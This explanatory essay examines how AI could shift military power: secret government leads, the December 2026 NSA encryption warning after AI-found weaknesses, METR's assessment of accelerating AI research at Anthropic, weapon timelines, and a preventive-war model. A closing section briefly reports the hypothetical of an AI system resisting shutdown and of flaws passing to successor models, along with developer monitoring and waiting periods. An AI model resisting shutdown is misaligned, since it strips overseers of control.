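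One US official's experience suggests that government tools can lag well behind commercial ones. The official, who was unnamed, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, and blamed missing connections more than weak models. Users of the Pentagon's chatbot portal couldn't build their own AI agents or give the software access to their email. This is one person's estimate about unclassified office software, and it doesn't cover the best tools on classified networks. Still, an organisation can have a very good model and get little out of it. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thought AI's military impact would depend mostly on how well armed forces absorb it.

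### Leads in data, adaptation and use

An army can have a secret capability that no civilian can match even if it is behind in base models, the general-purpose models that companies train before anyone adapts them.

Data is the most likely source of such a lead. Suppose a navy has 40 years of underwater recordings of foreign submarines. A fairly small model trained on them could probably identify a submarine better than any public frontier model, because public models haven't been trained on such recordings. The advantage would last as long as the recordings stayed secret, however much public models improved.

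A government can also adapt a commercial model, for instance by having the supplier make it answer some requests it would normally refuse, and develop ways of using it that nobody outside the government has thought of. Tests of the public version would not show what an experienced team can do with the adapted version and a live feed of intercepted radio signals.

A secret lead in base models would make public research on AI's abilities and dangers out of date. A secret lead in data or in how models are used would leave that research sound, but make it a poor guide to what a particular military can do. The United States seems likely to have secret leads in data and use, but not a large one in base models.

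### Unreleased models

AI companies keep their own secrets, and some of their unreleased models are more capable than anything they sell. The delay before release is usually short because a company earns little from a model it hasn't released.

Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough measure of the gap. Anthropic restricted the model to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, then offered a model of the same class to the public about two months later, in June. The CyberWire reported that the NSA was using Mythos in the meantime. Mozilla was using it too, and fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found in Firefox. The government was therefore ahead of the public, but not of every private company. The two-month figure excludes the time before April when only Anthropic had the model.

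The same delay hides more when progress is faster. In November, the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. If so, a six-month delay now hides about as much progress on those tasks as a one-year delay used to.

Governments may have more access to unreleased AI models than the public knows. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines these models more thoroughly than anyone has disclosed, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei names no source or model. The report fits the pressure officials put on Anthropic and OpenAI in June, but "rejected" could mean anything from a ban to a request for another week of testing.

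### The encryption warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told operators of American military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The agency had given similar advice for years because of quantum computers, but this time it also cited private reports from AI companies of "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in ITPro's *Confused by warnings?*).

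Under the advisory, operators were to list the public-key algorithms they use, update the software that secures web connections, and find equipment that can't be patched, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that they were to isolate and monitor any system they couldn't fix immediately.

The NSA issued a calmer statement the same day with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). British officials and the companies then added details.

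| Who | How serious they called it | What they added |
|---|---|---|
| NSA alone, 2 December | A "significant threat", alongside quantum computing | AI companies made the discoveries, which affect systems now in use |
| NSA, CISA and the White House office, 2 December | Not "an immediate and widespread threat" | They had consulted the companies |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | No immediate threat | The discovery is new and valid; organisations with sensitive data should move faster |
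| OpenAI and Anthropic, 5 December | Not "an immediate threat to the public" | Each found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models |

The NSA signed both American statements, which *Confused by warnings?* presents as a disagreement. Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam told ITPro that they are about different questions. One is whether anyone can break well-built encryption now. The other is whether somebody could record encrypted messages today and read them later, which the NSA said adversaries are already preparing to do.

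The answer to the second question can be a reason to hurry even if no attack works yet. Suppose an agency needs three years to replace its encryption, and its messages must stay secret for 25. A message sent on the last day of the old system must stay secret until 28 years from now. The old encryption therefore has to withstand 28 more years of progress in mathematics, AI and quantum computing, and a system with a known weakness may not last that long.

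Officials denied only a threat that was both immediate and widespread, so their sentence would be true even if a few systems faced a threat next month or every system faced one in 2030.

Much about the findings remains secret. On 2 December a US official declined to say which companies had reported the weaknesses, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a *Wall Street Journal* story published by Hindustan Times. OpenAI and Anthropic identified themselves three days later. In a joint statement published by OpenAI, they said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and they did not name the affected algorithms. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

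VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government about unexpectedly fast progress, and that private talks had been going on since the summer. He says the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also says the administration asked them to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement confirms that two companies reported weaknesses to the government, but VandeHei is the only source for the request to pause.

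### Anthropic's published papers were a different matter

Two days before the warning, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Many people assumed this had alarmed the NSA, and Otto's article linked the two on the day of the warning. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the investor Nic Carter, whose two possible explanations for the warning were that a laboratory had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve the problems behind current encryption, or that the NSA was worried about lattices.

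OpenAI and Anthropic ruled out the lattice explanation on 5 December by saying that the weaknesses were unrelated to those papers and did not affect the post-quantum standards. The secret findings concern encryption already in use, and outsiders can't check them the way any mathematician can check the published work on the new encryption.

The published attack is also far from practical use. It requires a quantum computer, and Vadim Lyubashevsky, a cryptographer at IBM, said it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits (ITPro, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

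### What an outside analyst could conclude

An analyst reading all this on 6 December could be fairly sure that the weaknesses exist. The companies had little to gain from inventing a flaw in systems they use themselves, and Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was valid. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA had briefed the NCSC. The British confirmation is therefore not fully independent, though the NCSC has mathematicians who could check what they were shown.

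The analyst could also infer which kind of encryption is affected. Post-quantum standards replace public-key systems, so adopting them would do little about a flaw in the ciphers that encrypt the bulk of a message. Advice to adopt them therefore suggests that the flaw is in RSA, elliptic-curve cryptography (a newer public-key method) or a related system. It may involve some of the mathematics that Cocks and Williamson worked on half a century ago.

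The size of the weakness is impossible to infer. A typical elliptic-curve key takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps to break. Imagine a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second, and three possible discoveries:

| Steps needed after the discovery | Time on that machine |
|---|---|
| 2¹²⁸ (no improvement) | About 11 trillion years |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | About 40,000 years |
| 2⁸⁰ | About two weeks |

A discovery that cut the work of breaking the encryption to 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be historic. The attack would be about 270 million times faster than the best known method, but still too slow to use for spying. If a discovery cut the work to 2⁸⁰ steps, a rich government could read selected messages. Officials could honestly call either discovery a "significant threat", and could perhaps also deny that the threat was immediate and widespread.

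The analyst also could not tell whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. The agency kept quiet about differential cryptanalysis for years, and a public warning in 2026 shows only that it now thinks others may find them. VandeHei's report that the news "spooked" the NSA suggests surprise, but the agency might be just as alarmed to learn that private companies had found something it was using itself. It is equally unclear whether China has made the same discovery.

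If the talks began in the summer, the existence of the findings stayed secret for roughly three to six months, compared with 27 years at GCHQ. This is only a partial measure of the lead, which continues because the methods are still secret.

### How AI could shorten the life of secrets

Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what ministers said at a meeting about war plans, from technological secrets, such as an algorithm or a trick in weapon design. AI threatens them in different ways.

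Social secrets leave traces, and AI makes those traces easier to combine. Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2023 that a language model could infer personal details such as location and income from people's Reddit comments, and that up to 85 per cent of its first guesses were correct. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, told Pruet and colleagues that enemies could use AI to find American forces through patterns in their operations. But reconstructing a cabinet discussion is much harder than guessing where someone lives, and Pruet and colleagues leave open whether AI could do it.

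A technological secret is vulnerable even if it leaves no trace, because anyone clever enough can rediscover it. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in under three years. AI could make such work much cheaper, at least where it is mostly reasoning. The encryption findings are a recent example of how much models can discover in mathematics.

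As a rough guide, suppose a secret would last 16 years at the ordinary pace of public research, as differential cryptanalysis did. It would last eight years if AI doubled that pace, and about 19 months if AI made research ten times faster. These estimates assume that the secret's owner makes no further discoveries. An agency with its own AI could keep making them, possibly in a data centre whose work no rival can observe, so it might stay just as far ahead even if each secret expired sooner.

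Faster discovery is a problem for governments because they plan to keep some information secret for 50 or 75 years and some weapon designs indefinitely. Replacing an encryption system doesn't protect messages that a rival has already copied.

Asking researchers to stop is also less likely to protect a secret when many groups study the same problem. IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis worked for years, partly because few people outside government studied ciphers in the 1970s. In 2026 two companies independently found weaknesses within months of each other. They quoted the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies have a commercial interest in that argument, and a pause could still give people time to replace vulnerable systems or keep a working method from thieves. But it would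 give them less time if a laboratory in another country were already close to the same result.

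## What would self-improving AI do for military power?

Self-improving AI would probably speed up weapons research long before it sped up the deployment of new weapons. An army also has to test a weapon, build it in quantity and train people to use it, and better software shortens those steps much less than it shortens design. Cyber operations are the main exception, because the weapons are software.

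### The self-improvement loop

Recursive self-improvement happens when AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster or better. A company might have its current model write and run thousands of small experiments, one of which reveals a cheaper way to train models. The company then uses that method to train its next model, which runs better experiments.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term only for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people. By that definition, self-improvement hasn't happened yet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on 30 November that models still couldn't do this but could become capable of it "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Some of the disagreement about whether self-improvement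 has started is about definitions, because many people also use the term for the partial loop that companies already run.

Better models make research faster, but each improvement tends to take more research than the last, because people find the easy ideas first. Self-improvement speeds up only if the first effect is larger. The table shows two invented cases in which the first generation of a model takes 12 months to develop.

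| Generation | Research speed doubles each time, work grows 1.5 times | Research speed grows 1.5 times each time, work doubles |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 9 months | 16 months |
| Third | 6.8 months | 21 months |
| Fourth | 5.1 months | 28 months |

In the right-hand column, the loop gradually dies out even though AI does the research faster each time. If the left-hand column continued forever, an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years. That is impossible, so something would have to slow it down, most likely a limit on computing power. A training run can occupy a data centre for months. If every generation needs three months of training that nobody can shorten, it will take at least that long, however clever the researchers are.

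Economists have built much more careful versions of this model. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that some of these models predict many years of progress in a few months once AI agents automate the research, but that experts still disagreed significantly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best public evidence on how far AI self-improvement has progressed comes from METR. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

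METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger thezvi quotes this main finding in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A well-specified task has a clear test of success, such as whether a program runs or crashes. The estimate depends heavily on how METR measured progress.

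| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, possibly 1.3 or 3 |
| Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible reasons why the last figure is lower than Anthropic's own. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

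Researchers at METR guessed that about 80 per cent of the speed-up could be due to AI, as Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20 per cent without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, but thought that causes other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said that most of the gain came from AI helping people, not from AI working alone.

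Anthropic's code output points the same way. By the company's count in June, its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as between 2021 and 2025. This doesn't mean they were doing eight times as much research, because researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put the figure through several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation, which some of Kwa's colleagues dispute, assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

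METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, and it said it might have missed important ones. In its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR added that the estimate could be too low because research automation is still increasing, or too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers.

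That last weakness matters for military uses. METR's estimate probably applies fairly well to writing code that breaks into computers, because such code either works or doesn't. The estimate is a poor guide to how fast AI is getting better at writing campaign plans, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose whether they depended on the removed material.

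Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

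Outsiders are in much the same position with this evidence as with a secret weapons test, even though no government classified it. They can examine the benchmark trend, which covers the past. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models, which an analyst would need to judge whether the self-improvement loop will speed up or stall. The blogger thezvi concludes from a simple extrapolation that full self-improvement may be less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck. That goes further than METR did, and most of the evidence needed to test it is in the redacted pages.

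### Anthropic's own threshold

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that one of the two ways to meet it is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to that.

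The other way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect two years' worth of ordinary progress in a single year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed in current models. It did not specify which future models it meant, how much faster they would make its research, or when.

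METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold even earlier, with the models it had on 15 July. According to Zinner, METR calculated that the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

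Investors can sue a company that misleads them, so the statement deserves more weight than an ordinary press release. But a company about to list its shares also has a reason to present its product as improving fast. Either way, Anthropic was describing a faster development cycle that still involved people.

### From better models to better weapons

No comparable study has measured whether AI is speeding up weapons development. Faster self-improvement would produce better models, which could help with some later steps toward military power more than others.

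| Step | What better software could shorten | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons research | Calculations, simulations, searches for new materials | Experiments on real materials |
| Prototypes | Drawings, control software | Making and assembling parts |
| Tests | Simulated trials, analysis of results | Firing, flying and wearing out real equipment |
| Production | Schedules, factory software, designs that are easier to build | Machine tools, explosives, skilled workers |
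| Training and doctrine | Simulators, draft manuals | Units' practice, and agreement among commanders on how to fight |

People already disagree about the research step. Pruet and colleagues contrast Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, with Kapoor and Narayanan, the computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology" and warn that it might even slow science down. If a model can make good predictions from a wrong theory, researchers may have less reason to look for a better one. Pruet's team thinks the case for faster science is getting stronger but finds very few measurements of any speedup. The encryption findings of December 2026 support that case only for mathematics, where researchers can test an idea without building anything.

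An army also needs access to the best models, which a national lead in AI research doesn't guarantee. The strongest public evidence of self-improvement comes from Anthropic, which the Pentagon has excluded from its classified networks. American forces can still use other companies' models.

### A ten-year weapon

A hypothetical weapon needs four years of design, three of testing and three of production. If each step must finish before the next one starts, the weapon takes ten years.

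| Change | Design | Testing | Production | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 3 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Design ten times faster | 0.4 | 3 | 3 | 6.4 |
| Design ten times faster and testing time halved | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.9 |
| Instant design, nothing else changed | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Designing a weapon ten times faster makes the whole project only about 1.6 times faster. Making design instant would then save less than five more months, while halving the testing time would save a year and a half. Once an army can design weapons quickly, it gains more from additional test ranges and factories than from a better AI model.

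In a real project, an army can start production before it finishes testing, but if a late test reveals a fault, it has to repair everything it has already built. Adding two years of training would raise the total from 6.4 to 8.4 years. AI could also produce ten designs in the time engineers now need for one, but nine of them would have to wait if there is only one test range.

The delay is much shorter for some weapons than for others. Ukraine's drone makers can update the guidance software on a drone they already mass-produce without manufacturing anything new, and the update may need only a few days of trials. A submarine takes years to build even after its design is finished. Self-improving AI would therefore probably change cheap, replaceable weapons first and large ones last. This may help a country with many small drones more than one with a few expensive ships.

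### Why cyber operations may come first

In a cyber operation, design means finding a flaw in the target's software and writing code to exploit it. The attackers can test the code on their own copy of the software, and production means copying a file. If design takes 20 weeks and testing takes one, making design ten times faster cuts the total from 21 weeks to three, a sevenfold gain compared with a 1.6-fold gain for the ten-year weapon.

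Software is also where AI models seem to be improving fastest. Pruet and colleagues call a system "spiky" if it has extraordinary abilities in a few narrow areas, and give cybersecurity as an example. A country could therefore gain a large advantage in hacking while its AI was still ordinary at planning a campaign or designing an engine.

Several things limit that advantage. Attackers have to learn what software the target runs, which may require a spy, and get their code onto networks not connected to the internet. Defenders can use similar models to find the same flaws first, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Once attackers use a flaw, the victim may find and repair it within days, so a stockpile of cyber weapons may lose its value much faster than a stockpile of missiles.

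### Undersea sensing and missile submarines

OpenAI's paper, by Pruet and colleagues, offers a thought experiment about submarines in which, by 2030, AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The next ten years then bring a century of ordinary progress, so by 2040 the science reaches the level otherwise expected in 2130.

The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles into the 2080s. In the example, before the last submarine begins its first patrol, sensing technology is 50 years beyond what the navy would have expected at the end of the submarine's life. The navy would have designed them to hide from sensors that were long out of date.

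Missile submarines matter because they are hard to find. An enemy that destroyed every American bomber and land-based missile would still face retaliation from the sea. Britain, France and Russia also rely on submarines for this protection. If a rival could track the submarines, it might hope to destroy them too, which would give it more reason to attack first. The US Navy could keep them closer to home, use more decoys or put more warheads on aircraft, but it could not quickly replace twelve submarines.

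The scenario has some basis in current research. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors are exceptionally good at detecting this. But the sensors are hard to use at sea because they must be kept very cold. AI is beginning to help researchers look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, although Pruet and colleagues know of no confirmed breakthrough. Engineers also use AI to separate a submarine's faint signal from background noise and to combine several types of signal.

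A magnetic sensor's range grows much more slowly than its sensitivity, so progress in sensitivity would improve submarine detection less than it suggests. The magnetic disturbance from a hull weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so a sensor that is ten times more sensitive can detect it only about 2.2 times farther away and covers about 4.6 times the area. Detecting a submarine ten times farther away would take a sensor a thousand times more sensitive, and natural variations in the earth's magnetic field might mask the signal anyway. A navy would still have to build the sensors and spread them over an ocean.

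Faster science would also help submarines hide, for example through better ways to cancel a hull's magnetic field. But a navy can replace a network of sensors more cheaply than a fleet of submarines, so the searchers could probably use new discoveries sooner. Pruet and colleagues chose the tenfold figure as an illustration, not a forecast. The example shows that a 40-year weapon is poorly suited to a period of very fast research, whether or not sensing is the field that speeds up.

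### RAND's "wonder weapons"

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025) is testimony given to the US Senate for RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon. Artificial general intelligence means AI with human-level or greater ability across a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of people.

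The first of Mitre's five problems is that such AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives whoever gets it first a decisive advantage. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", which would exploit so many flaws in an enemy's defences that the enemy could not strike back in cyberspace. The phrase adapts a Cold War term for a nuclear attack that destroys the other side's ability to retaliate.

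To defeat a nuclear power, a cyber strike would have to disable the systems that command its missiles. A country that lost only its hackers' computers could still launch them. The attacker could not rehearse on those command systems without risking discovery, and one submarine still able to launch could make the attempt disastrous. Against a country without nuclear weapons, or in a limited war over an island, disabling radar and communications for a week might well be enough to win.

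Mitre's second problem, by contrast, concerns slower changes in the balance of power, such as whether it becomes easier to hide forces or to find them. Mitre cites the history of military innovation as evidence that adopting a technology well usually matters more than inventing it first. Mitre nevertheless wants the US government to look for possible routes to a wonder weapon by letting military staff experiment with AI on suitable networks, and to prepare plans in case China develops one first.

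### Whether a small lead could be decisive

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to defeat or coerce its rivals without unacceptable losses. According to Pruet and colleagues, two widely read works examine how even a small lead could become decisive if AI progresses quickly: *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others.

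The argument relies on AI speeding up its own development. If one country is four months ahead of another at the ordinary pace of research, it has made four months' more progress. But if its AI then makes research ten times faster, it will make 40 months' worth of ordinary progress in the four months before its rival reaches the same point. The leader can use its better models to design weapons, as well as the robots and factories that make them. Aschenbrenner compared the possible result with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with far better technology quickly defeated a large Iraqi army.

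Pruet and colleagues add two reasons why the gap might be wide. First, models have so far tended to improve at many things at once, so the country that reaches one important threshold first may reach several. Second, small differences in planning ability can have sudden effects, because the side that plans further ahead can set traps its enemy cannot see. For example, if an army leaves a supply road open as a trap and the danger becomes apparent only eight moves ahead, an opponent whose software looks seven moves ahead will take the road. Looking one move further would be enough to avoid it.

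However, armies may be slow to adopt AI. Danzig, the former navy secretary, compared an army that can't absorb it to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Kapoor and Narayanan also expect slow adoption, and manufacturing adds further delays. A rival also doesn't have to match every new weapon, because it may be able to protect itself by much simpler means, such as moving its missiles around on trucks or disconnecting a network.

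The lead may not last. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that AI models anyone can download are about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. That estimate compares downloadable models with closed ones, not one country with another, though some of the best downloadable models are Chinese. The gap could also be longer if the leading company kept a fast-improving model to itself.

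Both sides could agree that AI will soon do research very quickly. They differ on whether it will also speed up what comes after research, such as testing, manufacturing and reorganising an army, before rivals can catch up or defend themselves. Aschenbrenner's conclusion depends on those steps becoming fast, while Danzig assumes that people and institutions will keep them slow.

The earlier examples show that a four-month lead matters more for a weapon that can be developed quickly. The ten-year weapon still takes 6.4 years after design becomes ten times faster. If a rival starts four months later and works at the same speed, the leader will have the weapon to itself for only four months, and the rival will have had six years to prepare. The cyber weapon takes three weeks, so the leader could finish it and use it before its rival even had an equally capable model.

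Current evidence supports Danzig on physical weapons. AI research has sped up at Anthropic, but nothing public shows a similar speedup at test ranges or shipyards, and the Pentagon has had trouble even adapting target recognition to different drones. This doesn't refute Aschenbrenner, who was writing about much more capable AI than anyone has now. In cyber operations, a short lead could already matter a great deal.

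It is also unclear how far computing power would decide the outcome. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times its enemy's computing power could make discoveries decisively faster, and find no good answer yet. They suggest tracking how much AI output each country can sustain and how quickly it could redirect its data centres in an emergency. A country with plenty of computing power spread among shopping websites might still need months to put it to military use.

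### What an unreliable or misaligned system would do to the lead

Fast research is less useful if its results are often wrong. In the ten-year weapon example, AI might finish each design in 0.4 years but have half its designs fail the three-year test. If every failure sent the project back to the start, passing the test would take two attempts on average, or 6.8 years. The total would then be 9.8 years, barely less than the original ten, which assumed that the engineers' design passed the first time. Testers would normally catch some faults early, so the actual delay should be shorter. An army that skipped the tests to protect its lead would discover the faults in combat.

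A different problem is misalignment, in which a system acts in ways its designers or operators didn't intend, though it may perform very well. Mitre describes an extreme case in which a system resists being turned off because a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal. A country with such a system might have the world's best military AI but be unable to use it safely, and the system might endanger both that country and its rivals.

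The loop could make this worse. If a model helps to train its successor, it may pass on a flaw that its developers haven't noticed, and every weapon designed with the later models could share a weakness. An enemy who found that weakness could exploit them all at once. People might also find it harder to follow the research. Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes", according to Zinner, and it plans to record critical development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

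Checking a new model takes time, which reduces the lead. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, though he recommended 60 to 90 days. When a new generation takes many months, a two-week wait adds little delay. If models could improve their successors very quickly, a 14-day wait would limit development to about 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four.

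A government that believed a few months could decide a war would be reluctant to accept such a delay. In his January memo, Hegseth already treated imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than moving too slowly. But if the system turned out to be misaligned, the months saved by skipping the checks would have gone into building weapons the leader could not trust.

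## Would secret progress in self-improving AI make war more likely?

Secret progress would probably raise the risk of war if a rival suspected it but couldn't measure it. A rival that suspects nothing has no reason to attack, and one that can see that the progress is slow has little reason to. War would still be unlikely, because attacking a nuclear-armed country is so dangerous.

### Preventive war as a commitment problem

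A state begins a preventive war to keep a rival from becoming stronger. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should both do better by agreeing to divide whatever they dispute roughly as a war would divide it. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon explained why they sometimes can't reach such an agreement. A rising state can promise to be generous, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may choose to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning.

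Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining a decisive advantage over China that would bind it afterwards, when international pressure would no longer work. He raises the possibility of training American AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a model without that rule. He thinks the United States may be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. China would also need some way to check that the model had the rule.

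*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds that the United States would struggle to reassure a rival that was very confident the US would both gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. Most rivals would be less sure, and even a partly credible promise might keep them from becoming afraid enough to attack.

### A model of gradual and abrupt gains

Pruet and colleagues compare two ways AI might improve, in a scenario where one country leads and the other is permanently behind. If the benefits arrive gradually, the country behind would lose more by attacking than by waiting. But if they arrive in a jump that quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, the country behind may lose more by waiting.

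In a simple model with invented numbers, two countries divide a prize worth 1, such as influence over a region, in each of two periods. One country, the follower, is behind in AI but for now would have an even chance of winning a war between them.

- If the follower attacks now, it has a 50 per cent chance of holding the prize in both periods. That is worth 1 on average, or 0.9 after subtracting 0.1 for the cost of the war.
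- If it accepts peace, it gets at most 0.6 now. The leader could expect 0.4 from fighting over this period alone (0.5 minus the cost), so it won't settle for less than that.
- In the second period, the leader concedes only what the follower could expect from fighting then, which is the follower's later chance of winning minus 0.1.

Peace is therefore worth 0.6 plus the later chance minus 0.1. The follower attacks if that later chance is below 40 per cent.

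| AI progress before the second period | Follower's later chance of winning | Value of peace | Value of war now | Follower's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 | Wait |
| Gradual | 45% | 0.95 | 0.90 | Wait |
| Abrupt | 10% | 0.60 | 0.90 | Attack |

If the leader's research is secret, the follower has to guess which row it is in. If it thinks a jump has probability *q*, its expected later chance is 45 per cent minus 35 per cent times *q*, which drops below 40 per cent when *q* is more than one in seven. A follower that thought gradual progress five times as likely as a jump would therefore still attack, although in most such cases no jump would have come.

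### Which assumptions carry the result

The 14 per cent comes from invented numbers and has no meaning outside the example. Four assumptions do most of the work.

The leader can't make a binding promise. If it could guarantee the follower 0.3 in the second period, peace would be worth 0.9 to the follower, which would then gain nothing by attacking.

The example also assumes fairly small losses from war. If those losses were 0.3 instead of 0.1, attacking would be worth only 0.7, while the leader would concede up to 0.8 immediately to avoid a fight. The follower would then choose peace even if it were certain to lose everything later. In a nuclear war, both countries could lose far more than any prize is worth.

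This calculation assumes that an attack decides the outcome of both periods. If the leader could rebuild its data centres and still make the jump, a successful attack would win the follower only the first period. The attack would then be worth 0.4, less than the 0.6 available in peace.

Finally, the leader never concedes more than 0.6 in the first period. A leader that looked further ahead might offer the whole prize then to get safely to the second period, and the follower would accept. But the longer a country expects to be dominated, the harder it is to compensate in advance. If the new balance of power lasted for two periods instead of one, even the whole prize would be too little, since peace would be worth 1.1 to the follower and war 1.4.

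### How well the model fits the United States and China

In a chapter of the RAND essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon doubts that AI would weaken a nuclear power as much as it does in the model's abrupt case. An attacker could never rehearse a strike on all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, and the defender could add decoys or hide weapons in new places. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI is much less of a threat to the survival of a country with well-protected nuclear weapons.

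In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and similarly judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one. The commitment problem can explain such an attack too, because a leader's position is getting worse when a rival is about to catch up. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

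However, leaders act on what they believe, and they may expect a jump that isn't coming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire human-level AI. A Chinese official who took these statements literally might conclude that China could not accept second place. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection, therefore advises a country in the lead not to oversell AI's military potential. He adds that AI companies have strong reasons to oversell it, because bold claims attract investment.

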